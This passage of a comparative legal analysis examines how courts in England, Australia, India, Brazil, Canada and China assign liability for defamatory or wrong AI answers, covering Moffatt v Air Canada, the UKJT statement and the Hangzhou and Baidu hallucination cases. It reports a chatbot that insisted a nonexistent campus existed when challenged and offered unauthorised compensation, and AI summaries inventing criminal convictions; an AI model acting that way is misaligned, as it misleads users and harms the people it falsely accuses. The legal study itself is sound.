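Companies less directly involved in producing the text will look to section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996. It protects a defendant who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and neither knew nor had reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act defines the author as the originator of the statement, and nobody has decided who originates a statement that a model composes. It also says that a person does not become an author, editor or publisher merely by providing a system through which others retrieve, copy or distribute a statement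 electronically. The Act does not list generating a statement, but courts can extend the list by analogy, and a developer that only licenses its model would ask them to do so. The developer would find it hardest to show that it had no reason to believe it was contributing to defamation. The defence is of little use to any developer if a general awareness that models invent allegations defeats it. If a court instead requires knowledge of the particular allegation, a developer can rely on the defence until someone complains about that allegation.

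Section 10 of the 2013 Act may give a supplier more practical protection. A court can hear a claim against someone other than the author, editor or commercial publisher only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those people. If a British business has posted the text under its own name, the claimant would normally have to sue that business first.

Section 5 of the 2013 Act, which protects website operators, fits generated text poorly. It covers statements that the operator did not post, and the operator can lose the defence by mishandling a complaint about a poster whom the claimant cannot identify. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that nobody can say who the poster of an AI-generated statement is. The UK has also kept an older version of the EU's host privilege, in regulations from 2002 that cover information provided by a recipient of the service. As under the DSA, a generated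 answer does not meet that description, so an AI company in England has a better argument under the 1996 Act than as a host.

### Australia between Voller and Defteros

Australia's highest court has explained more fully than any English court how much help with a statement makes someone its publisher. In *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller* (2021), newspapers and a broadcaster had posted stories about Dylan Voller, a former inmate of a youth detention centre, on their Facebook pages, and members of the public had added comments that he said were defamatory. The High Court of Australia held by five to two that the media companies had published the comments, because they had encouraged and assisted the commenters by setting up the pages and inviting responses. The companies were publishers even though they had neither written the comments nor known of them, since a publisher need not intend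 to defame anyone.

A year later, *Google v Defteros* (2022) set a limit. A search for George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, produced a link to a newspaper article about him. The trial judge awarded him A$40,000, but the High Court decided for Google, again by five to two, because the search result was not itself defamatory and Google had only made the article easier to find, without helping to write it or put it online. The court left open whether a paid link would be different.

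A generated answer falls under *Voller* rather than *Defteros*, and the case for treating the company as a publisher is probably stronger than it was in *Voller*. The media companies there were publishers of other people's words because they had encouraged them, whereas an AI company's own assistant composes the allegation. Google avoided liability in *Defteros* because the defamation was on another page, but an AI summary contains the defamation itself. South Australia's appeal court had already held in *Google v Duffy* (2017) that Google was responsible for defamatory search extracts after a complaint, even though those extracts came from someone else's website.

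Recent statutory protections change little. Since July 2024, New South Wales has exempted search engines from defamation liability for automated search results, and several other parts of Australia have similar rules. The exemption covers only results that identify a webpage by its title, link, or an extract or image from it, so it does not cover a summary in new words. Online services also have a defence if they offer a complaints procedure and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint, but it excludes the "author, originator or poster" of the material. An AI company would have to argue that it did not originate the output, even though it has no outside author to name.

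A developer that only supplies the model can rely on *Defteros* more plausibly, since it never communicates with the reader. But if it runs the model for a deployer and returns each answer, it is hard to argue that it merely helped people find existing text, because running the model produced the harmful words. Releasing a model for download is much closer to supplying a tool, and neither High Court decision treats supplying a tool alone as publication.

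### India's section 79

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act 2000 is a broad safe harbour that frees an intermediary from liability for third-party information it hosts or makes available. To qualify, the intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing its recipient, or selecting or modifying the information. Either way, it must also follow the government's due diligence rules. It loses protection if it helped to commit the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove material once it has actual knowledge of it. In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court of India held that actual knowledge requires a court order or a government notification, so a victim's complaint alone is generally not enough.

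This safe harbour would greatly benefit AI companies, but a generated answer is hard to fit within it. As under the DSA, an answer drawn only from the model's training is not third-party information. A summary of websites comes closer to qualifying, but the assistant selects and rewrites passages, which the conditions forbid. The company might cite *MySpace v Super Cassettes* (2016), in which the Delhi High Court held that automated changes to the format of users' videos did not count as modification. The decision is only partly helpful, because MySpace's software did not change the substance of the videos.

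Government rules have made the position in India less clear. Amendments in force since February 2026 require intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic audio, images or video to label the results, which implies that the provider of such a tool can be an intermediary. But the definition of synthetic content does not cover plain text, and rules made under an Act cannot widen the Act's safe harbour.

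Even if a company loses the safe harbour, the claimant must still prove defamation, including publication. A developer that has licensed its model to an Indian business and never receives users' questions would therefore first deny that it published anything, and might never need to rely on section 79.

### Brazil's ruling on Article 19

Brazil is a civil-law country, and its debate has centred on when a platform must remove content. Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, made platforms liable for third-party content only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held by eight votes to three that this rule was partly unconstitutional because it gave fundamental rights too little protection. Until Congress passes a new law, a platform can be liable for most unlawful content if it ignores a private notice.

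Defamation is the main exception. For offences against a person's honour, the court kept the court-order requirement, although platforms may still act on a private complaint. It added that once a judge has found a statement unlawful, social networks must remove identical copies on notice, without a new order for each one. The ruling thus helped defamation victims less than it helped victims of most other unlawful posts.

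The court also presumed platforms liable, even without notice, for unlawful content in paid advertising and in artificial distribution networks, unless they show they acted diligently and within a reasonable time. The ruling gives chatbots as an example of such networks. That passage is about automated accounts that spread content and does not readily describe an assistant that answers one person's question, though claimants may still quote it against AI assistants.

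Article 19 applies to content generated by third parties, and an answer from the provider's own model does not naturally fit that description. In a defamation case, if a court accepted that a false answer was third-party content, the provider could usually wait for a court order before acting. If the answer was the provider's own content, neither Article 19 nor the court's exceptions would apply, and the claim would fall under Brazil's general civil and consumer law. A developer that only supplies the model does not run the service to which a removal order would normally apply, so Article 19 would do little to protect the developer or to help a claimant suing it.

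### The first lawsuits

No UK court had given judgment in a defamation claim over AI-generated content by 10 November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). In August 2026, Mishcon de Reya wrote that it remained to be seen how the English courts would respond to AI harms.

The most substantial Canadian claim ended before a hearing. Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026 for C$1.5 million. An AI overview had said he was on the national sex offender registry and had been convicted of offences including sexual assault. He found out when the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled a concert, which is unusually clear evidence that someone read the statement and that it did harm. He also pleaded that the overview had a defective design and that Google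 should have known it could produce falsehoods. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that he filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, which gave no reasons. No court had tested his allegations. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Crookes v Newton* (2011) that a bare hyperlink is not publication, but that ruling would have helped Google little because the overview itself contained the accusation.

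In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued after his photograph appeared with an article about another broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct. In January 2024 his lawyers asked the High Court for permission to serve the claim abroad on Microsoft in the US and on BNN, the Hong Kong company said to have supplied the article to Microsoft's MSN site. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary had already accepted service, according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024). This was a procedural step that did not decide who published the article. The New York Times later reported that BNN relied heavily on AI to produce its stories, but a dispute over a supplied article would mainly test the liability of a website that carries it, not of a model's developer. The Law Society of Ireland's *Law inadequate to AI challenges, DSBA webinar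 hears* reports that an Irish barrister said in May 2026 that nobody could be certain how AI would affect defamation actions until the higher courts published decisions.

Australia has had complaints about defamatory AI outputs but no judgments. Brian Hood, a mayor in the state of Victoria, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He later dropped the matter. In 2025 Google's AI summaries named a Sydney illustrator as the alleged killer of a three-year-old girl who disappeared in 1970. The illustrator had illustrated a newspaper story about the case, and the system misread the illustration credit as identifying the accused. Google corrected the error quickly, according to UTS (2026).

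The best-known Indian case against an AI developer is about copyright. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for using its reports, and also complained that ChatGPT had attributed invented stories to it. The second complaint resembles a defamation claim, because false attribution can damage a news agency's reputation. But a ruling on the copying would not decide whether OpenAI had published a defamatory statement, or whether section 79 covers text its model generated.

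## Negligence claims against developers and deployers in common-law countries

Defamation law helps only the outsider in the running example. The man who took the wrong dose and the woman who followed the wrong tax advice were harmed because they believed an answer, and if no contract covers their losses, they will usually have to sue in negligence. No English court appears to have applied negligence law to an AI failure. The UKJT's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms contains the most detailed prediction of how one would.

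### The UKJT Legal Statement

The UKJT published its final legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Six barristers led by Matthew Lavy KC wrote the 130-page statement, and LawtechUK, which created the UKJT, lists the academics and practising lawyers they consulted. Courts have cited the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker points out, so they may well cite this one. But Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the UKJT's warning not to rely on the statement for any particular set of facts. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters deliberately offered no opinion on what the law should be.

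The analysis covers only unintended harm. It excludes intellectual property, data protection, competition law, the economic torts (such as deliberately inducing someone to break a contract), public authorities' use of AI, and contracts that AI systems form. GEMA's copyright claim over song lyrics, for example, would fall outside it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's (UKJT) main conclusion is that English law can deal with AI harms without a special regime. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, has concluded that the law of England and Wales "provides insufficient protection" against the harms that advanced AI assistants are likely to cause. They disagree partly because the UKJT asked whether a court could decide these claims, while the institute asked whether people would be protected. A court that dismisses a claim because nobody was careless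 has still decided it, but the person harmed gets no compensation from that claim. In one of the institute's scenarios, described in Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, an assistant gradually moves a user towards intolerant political views, and negligence law does not treat a change of opinion as damage.

### The injured user's claim

A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard a reasonable person would have met, and that this caused an injury of a foreseeable kind. Courts extend duties of care to new situations by analogy with decided cases, and do so more readily for physical injury than for financial loss.

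A claimant who sues the company that runs an AI assistant should have little trouble establishing a duty of care. A business that invites the public to ask its assistant questions, and lets it answer medical ones, can expect somebody to act on the answers. Proving carelessness is harder, because a wrong answer does not show that anyone was careless. According to Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would have courts look at the human decisions that allowed the output, such as those in design, testing and deployment. A court may also ask whether the company took reasonable steps to choose its model and whether it should have used AI for the task at all. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, expects industry guidance and expert evidence to provide the standard for judging the company's conduct.

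A deployer would have difficulty defending a claim if it never tested its assistant on questions about medicines, or if it could easily have told the assistant to refer such questions to a pharmacist but didn't. A deployer that tested thoroughly has a real defence if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict how the model failed. In that case the injured man recovers nothing in negligence. Lavy acknowledged that respondents to the consultation had raised this gap.

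The injured man's conduct might also reduce his damages. The UKJT gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists (the example comes from Mishcon de Reya). A patient who noticed that the assistant's dose contradicted the leaflet in the packet, but took it anyway, would be in a similar position. Mills & Reeve report that courts are less likely to blame private users than commercial ones.

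Often a professional checks the software's output before it affects the victim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not they use the tool, and may even be negligent for failing to use an effective one. The tool's developer may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. A professional's check therefore protects the developer from liability mainly for errors that a competent professional would catch.

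The UKJT cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), for this division of responsibility. A breast implant had ruptured inside a patient. The manufacturer could have met its duty by adequately warning surgeons, without contacting patients. But it had received reports of unexplained ruptures and had not adequately warned surgeons about them, so the Supreme Court of Canada held it liable. The patient did not have to prove that her surgeon would have told her about the danger. An AI developer could similarly argue that it had warned the deployer, but under *Hollis* a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would be a weak defence if the developer had reports of a specific problem with doses.

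### Whether a general-purpose developer can foresee the harm

The UKJT considers the maker of a narrow application likely to be liable for foreseeable harm that its carelessness causes. It considers the developer of a general-purpose model, which it calls a foundation model, unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of the model, in Whittaker's summary. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives much the same reason as Wang and colleagues, that such a model has so many possible uses that any one of them is hard to foresee.

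That conclusion is narrower than it first appears. Nobody is liable in negligence for unforeseeable harm, so that half of the phrase gives model developers no special protection. The reference to insufficient testing matters more. It suggests that whoever adopts a model for a particular job should test it for that job. That makes sense when a hospital or software company has chosen the use, but it doesn't help a developer that runs the assistant itself, because no other company should have done the testing. Mandagere also reads the UKJT as accepting that a foundation model developer may owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm.

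Asking an assistant how much of a drug to take is an ordinary use. The injured man's lawyers might use a pure supplier's own records to prove that it foresaw this use. If the supplier published an evaluation of how its model handles medical questions, it had thought about people asking them. If it monitors traffic, it may know how often they do. Complaints from deployers could show that it knew about a particular kind of error.

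Foreseeability alone does not create a duty. English courts also require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties and ask whether a duty would be fair, and they are wary of duties owed to an indefinite class of people. A developer that has never dealt with the injured man can argue that they had no such relationship and that the duty would extend to an indefinite class. The same records can also help its defence, because a developer that tested its model, found a weakness and told its customers has done much of what a careful company should do. The evidence is most damaging to a developer that measured a high rate of dosing errors, changed nothing and kept promoting the model for health questions.

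According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks that an application developer, or anyone else in the supply chain, is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously released updates to address risks of harm. The authority for this is *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023). A company that said thieves had taken its bitcoin argued that the developers of the bitcoin software should help it regain control of it. The Court of Appeal held that the developers arguably owed duties to owners of the currency, because they controlled the software and had changed its code to fix bugs.

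*Tulip Trading* gives little support for a duty to everyone who uses an AI model. The court decided only that the claim was arguable. The claim also concerned fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that trustees and company directors owe, not the ordinary duty of care. The court's reasoning about control still fits a developer that runs its model on its own servers, but it fits much less well if the developer has released the model for download.

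A&O Shearman acknowledge that the rule might discourage updates but think a developer would usually run a greater risk by withholding a fix. If a court finds a duty, the failure to fix a known fault may itself be the breach. The UKJT's conclusion about foundation models is therefore most convincing for a developer that hands over its model and has no further part in how people use it, and less so for one that studies its users, measures the model's errors and keeps changing the product.

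### Criminal misuse and autonomous behaviour

If a criminal deliberately uses a model to hurt someone, the developer has a stronger defence than it would against a claim by an injured user. The UKJT compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The UKJT would make an exception if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UKJT would hold the developer of a more general-purpose system liable only in more extreme circumstances.

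The exception for obvious danger draws on cases about people who create a source of danger that others then exploit. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a company sold a ship for scrap knowing it would probably go to Bangladesh, where workers broke up ships in very dangerous conditions. A worker fell to his death, and the Court of Appeal let his widow's claim against the company proceed because it was arguable. The UKJT considers it "not impossible" that releasing a model known to be capable of certain harms, without suitable safeguards, could create liability on this basis, but expects such cases to be rare.

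A&O Shearman doubt the knife comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread damage. The comparison is also weak because a knife maker loses control of a knife once it is sold, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and close an account. The exception for a failure to prevent misuse could therefore apply much more often to hosted models than to knives. The claims against OpenAI over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a question of this kind. But the words "when it should have done" do not settle the hardest question, which is when a developer must prevent misuse. English law does not generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, so a claimant would still have to explain why this developer should have acted.

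The UKJT's view is much less favourable to developers when no criminal is involved and the AI itself causes harm by acting autonomously. It thinks the developer or deployer is then "highly likely" to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Courts usually do not let an adult escape liability just because a child in the adult's care made the final decision, and Mandagere reports that the UKJT applies this to AI by analogy.

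The law firms read this part of the statement differently. Pinsent Masons take it to mean that more autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. A&O Shearman emphasise the UKJT's concession that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law. Both readings are possible because greater autonomy gives the developer more reason to expect surprises in general but makes each one harder to predict. An invented drug dose is an easier case because developers know that their models make up facts, so "acts of the kind in question" are foreseeable even if the particular dose was not.

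### Wrong advice and pure economic loss

The taxpayer must prove more than a foreseeable loss. Courts restrict claims for pure economic loss partly because one careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that someone who gives careless advice can be liable for such losses, but only if they assumed responsibility to the person relying on it. The taxpayer therefore has to show that a company made the statement through its chatbot, that the company assumed responsibility to people like her, and that she reasonably relied on the statement.

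A chatbot's words normally count as those of the deployer that presents the chatbot as speaking for it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users.

HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that, under the January 2026 draft, a developer generally assumes responsibility only if it knows that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose. It need not know who they are or exactly what the chatbot told them. The maker of a tax assistant would meet that condition, but the developer of a general model would be much less exposed if it did not know that a customer had used it for tax advice. Whether the user's reliance was reasonable would depend on factors such as how the company marketed the tool, whether it was meant for consumers or professionals, and what people generally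 expect of language models.

The position is less clear when the developer offers the assistant under its own name. According to A&O Shearman, a provider that clearly labels its output as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to count as the maker of the statement. This could leave an English claimant worse off than the Munich publishers, because the Munich court treated Google's overview as Google's own statement and doubted that users would check its sources. The labels should carry less weight if the same company advertises its assistant as a reliable source of tax advice. The taxpayer could then complain about the advertising, which people at the company wrote and approved, as well as the answer. A provider may also make implied representations about how it developed and tested the tool. This is probably her best argument against a pure supplier, provided she saw its claims and relied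 on them.

The tort of deceit will rarely help a claimant, because she would have to show that people at the company intended the assistant to produce false statements, or were reckless about their truth, and that they intended users to believe those statements.

Australian law offers a simpler claim than negligence to someone who loses money by relying on an AI assistant's tax advice. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and people who lose money because of such conduct can claim compensation without proving carelessness. They must still show that the defendant engaged in the conduct. In *Google v ACCC* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that Google had not made the misleading claims in its advertisers' sponsored links, because ordinary users would understand that the claims came from the advertisers. A company whose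 own assistant composed the tax advice has no outside advertiser to attribute it to. A developer that only supplied the model could argue that users took the advice to come from the deployer.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's wrong advice comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for its reduced bereavement fares within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and, within a week, applied for a refund. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had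 used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, even though Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used the term. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

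The correct information on the linked page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* binds no court. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute on written evidence, without a hearing. In a message to other private law scholars, Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*) regards it as a small step from earlier cases that held companies liable for their pre-programmed tools. It may not extend those cases at all, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about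 how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot could have been following a script.

Rivers's treatment of fault is the weakest part of the decision as a guide to generative AI. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he had no evidence about the chatbot's design or testing. He relied on the contradiction between two parts of the website and the airline's failure to explain it. That was reasonable in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. If higher courts did the same whenever a model made a mistake, deployers would in effect be strictly liable for false answers. The UKJT's focus on design and testing would require more from the claimant. According to HSF Kramer, the UKJT said in its draft that further analysis was needed to determine whether an English court would reach the same result.

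The facts of Moffatt v Air Canada were unusually favourable to the claimant, because the airline's chatbot was explaining the airline's own fares to someone about to buy a ticket. A taxpayer could make a similar case against an accountancy firm whose assistant advised her on tax, but a court would hesitate if she had asked a retailer's shopping assistant. Damages for misrepresentation normally put claimants where they would have been without the false statement, so she could claim penalties and the cost of correcting her return, but probably not a tax saving that the assistant wrongly promised. Moffatt recovered more than this rule would usually allow, because the tribunal treated the bereavement fare as the flights' market value and so gave Moffatt the price the chatbot had offered.

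Rivers had no reason to ask who had built the chatbot. His reasoning would not apply to a supplier, because it depends on the airline's responsibility for its own website and its dealings with its customer, and a company that only provided the model would have had neither. The Hamm ruling against a medical practice in Germany also places responsibility on the business that offers the chatbot to its customers.

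### Hospitals and contribution from the developer

A deployer that has to pay a victim will want to recover the money from the company whose model failed. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) observes that the number of organisations involved in developing and applying AI makes it unclear who is responsible for an output. English law has no simple way of passing liability up the supply chain. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, but not for the AI itself, as is also the case in defamation.

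A few defendants owe non-delegable duties, which they cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that a school may be liable for a contractor's negligence when it outsources an essential part of what it has undertaken to do for a child in its care. Hospitals, prisons and care homes can be liable in the same way.

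The UKJT applies this rule to an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys an AI diagnostic tool from another company. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, even if the trust took all reasonable care. The man who took the wrong dose could use the same argument if a hospital had deployed the assistant for its patients, but not against an ordinary business, which would not have taken him into its care.

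The example probably overstates the patient's position, because the contractor in *Woodland* had to have been negligent and software cannot be. The patient would presumably have to show that people at the developer were careless, and might have no claim against either the developer or the trust if nobody could reasonably have avoided the fault. The trust might also argue that it bought a tool rather than delegating any of the patient's care. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable for a hidden defect in a tool from a reputable supplier, and Parliament later reversed that rule only for employees. This argument is stronger for software that measures a tumour on a doctor's instructions than for software that makes the diagnosis.

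A trust that pays the patient can ask the developer for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, and a court then divides the loss as it thinks fair. The developer must itself be liable to the patient for the same damage, which greatly limits the Act's use against general-purpose AI developers. The maker of the diagnostic tool may well be liable. But if that company built its tool on someone else's model, and the model's developer owed the patient no duty, neither the trust nor the toolmaker can get a contribution from that developer, and they can recover only what their contracts allow.

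### Contract terms between deployer and developer

The UKJT expects contracts to decide most disputes within the supply chain, and developers generally write those contracts to protect themselves. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes how a model developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular deployment and make the customer responsible for testing and oversight. According to EM Law (2026), suppliers commonly state in their terms that the output may contain errors and that the customer must verify it. A contract can also limit or rule out contribution claims, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out.

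*New tech, old law*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, says that AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens downstream but do offer basic indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses, for intellectual property claims over outputs. Such an indemnity might help a deployer facing a claim like GEMA's over song lyrics, but it would not help one whose assistant had given a patient the wrong dose or called a man a fraudster.

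Application developers are in the most difficult position. A&O Shearman calls them the "squeezed middle" because their customers may demand promises about accuracy that the model's developer refuses to give the application developer. A large buyer commissioning a bespoke system can negotiate over performance and caps on compensation, but the buyer of an off-the-shelf product often has to accept the seller's terms. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* says buyers should check whether the provider has the money or insurance to honour an indemnity.

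A deployer with an unfavourable contract cannot count on negligence law to give it better protection. In *1688782 Ontario Inc v Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), sandwich-shop owners lost sales after a meat supplier recalled its products. They had no direct contract with the supplier, so they sued it in negligence. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim, partly because businesses in a supply chain can protect themselves through their contracts. If an English or Canadian business lost customers because of its AI assistant's embarrassing outputs and sued the model's developer, the developer would probably make the same argument.

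English law puts some limits on these terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, exclusions in a business's standard terms generally have to be reasonable, and EM Law thinks AI disclaimers must be highly specific to pass that test. A business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence, and consumers have similar protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. So if the developer ran the assistant itself, the man who took the wrong dose could sue it for negligence whatever terms he had accepted. If the developer only supplied the model, its contract with the deployer would not bind the man, but he would still have to prove that the developer owed him a duty. The deployer may then have to bear the whole loss, even if the mistake came from the model.

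## How Chinese courts judge the fault of AI providers

Chinese courts have begun to decide whether AI companies took enough care, a question on which English lawyers can so far only predict how a court would rule. Chinese courts have ruled both for and against AI companies in cases about hallucinations, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court gave judges nationwide a common starting point. The defendant in such cases is usually the "provider", the term in Chinese regulations for a company that offers a generative AI service.

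### The Hangzhou hallucination case

On 29 June 2025 a relative of a university applicant asked a general-purpose chatbot about admissions at a Chinese university. The chatbot's provider had also developed the model. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist, insisted that it existed when the user objected, and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. When he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) reports that he sued there for 9,999 yuan.

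The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites the court's notice of 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect. Some accounts, including one by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, date the ruling to January 2026, when the national press covered it.

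The user argued that the company had to honour the chatbot's promise. The court disagreed, for four reasons. An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot make a promise itself or act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model to communicate an offer of compensation. The company had also never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. Finally, neither commercial practice nor common expectations entitled a user to rely on a randomly generated promise.

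Only the first of these reasons applies to every chatbot. A shop that sets up an assistant to quote prices or approve refunds uses it to communicate the shop's intentions, and customers have good reason to rely on the answers. A Chinese court could therefore follow the ruling and still hold a business to what its own sales assistant offers. The ruling is also consistent with *Moffatt*, because the Canadian tribunal compensated a customer for a careless misstatement and did not enforce a promise.

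The court refused to apply strict product liability, which would have made the user's case easier by not requiring him to prove carelessness. It classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, and instead applied Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for harming someone else's rights through fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard to inspect it against, and that information is not usually highly dangerous. It also reasoned that providers cannot adequately foresee or control what their models generate, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

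The point about control is the most debatable. A provider cannot foresee each answer, but it decides how to train the model, whether the model looks things up, and which questions the model refuses. The court itself relied on that kind of control when it later described what a careful provider should do.

### The Hangzhou test of care

The user said the false answer had made him miss a chance to apply and forced him to spend money checking facts and pursuing his claim. The court treated these as pure economic losses, so it would not infer wrongdoing from the harm alone, though it might have done so if the chatbot had damaged his reputation or property. He had to show that the company had breached a duty of care, which the court divided into three parts.

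A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says in Song and Wu's report that this is a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates such content.

The provider must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong. CTILS explains that when a professional question affects someone's safety or property, a general notice is not enough, and the provider must give a specific warning at an appropriate time and place.

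Lastly, the provider must take the measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate. The court's example was retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The service should be at least as reliable as the average service on the market, but the provider does not have to guarantee that every answer is correct. The court expected more of services that extend into fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

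The company met the standard of care because it had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, had used retrieval, and had completed the security filings and assessments that Chinese regulators require for its model. The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless, because the user had no evidence of loss and the false answer had not materially affected any decision about where to apply.

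Under this test, the taxpayer in the running example would probably lose to a provider with good warnings and ordinary accuracy measures, unless the court thought her question called for a specific warning about tax. The man who took the wrong dose has a better claim, because he was physically injured and a notice on a welcome page is a poor substitute for a warning next to the dose. But it is unclear whether a general assistant has to meet the higher standard for healthcare merely because it answers medical questions. If so, the standard would apply to nearly every general-purpose chatbot. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by not calling its product a health service, even if millions of people use it as one.

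Judging providers against industry practice also helps defendants. A user can win by showing that a company took less care than its competitors, but will struggle if all of them are equally careless.

### The lawyer whom Baidu's AI called a criminal

The search company Baidu lost a case in Nanjing over its AI's false statement that a lawyer had been convicted. Sina's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), which reproduces a report from the People's Court Daily, calls the parties only "Li" and "Company A". Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) names them as Li Xiaoliang, a Nanjing lawyer, and Baidu. Both describe the same false three-year sentence, photograph and remedy, so they are reporting the same case.

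In September 2024 Li searched for his name and profession. Baidu's "AI smart answer" stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes. He had no such conviction. Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained through several other channels. Sina reports that Baidu did nothing, while Legal Daily reports that the central falsehoods never completely disappeared. Li sued for deletion, an apology posted on Baidu's homepage for eight months, and more than 450,000 yuan.

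Baidu argued that it could not foresee hallucinations and was therefore not at fault. The trial court rejected this and ordered Baidu to apologise to Li in writing. It awarded no money because he had not proved his losses, and it did not order deletion because Baidu had removed the answer by then. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed Baidu's appeal. (MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the court as having "upheld an appeal", which gets the outcome the wrong way round.)

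### Why Baidu lost and the Hangzhou company won

The Nanjing court distinguished producing content from gathering information, as a traditional search engine does. Baidu had combined an invented conviction with a real photograph and displayed the result publicly. In the court's view, a company that actively processes and publishes information in this way has a higher duty to review it and control the risks. The Munich court reasoned similarly about Google's overviews.

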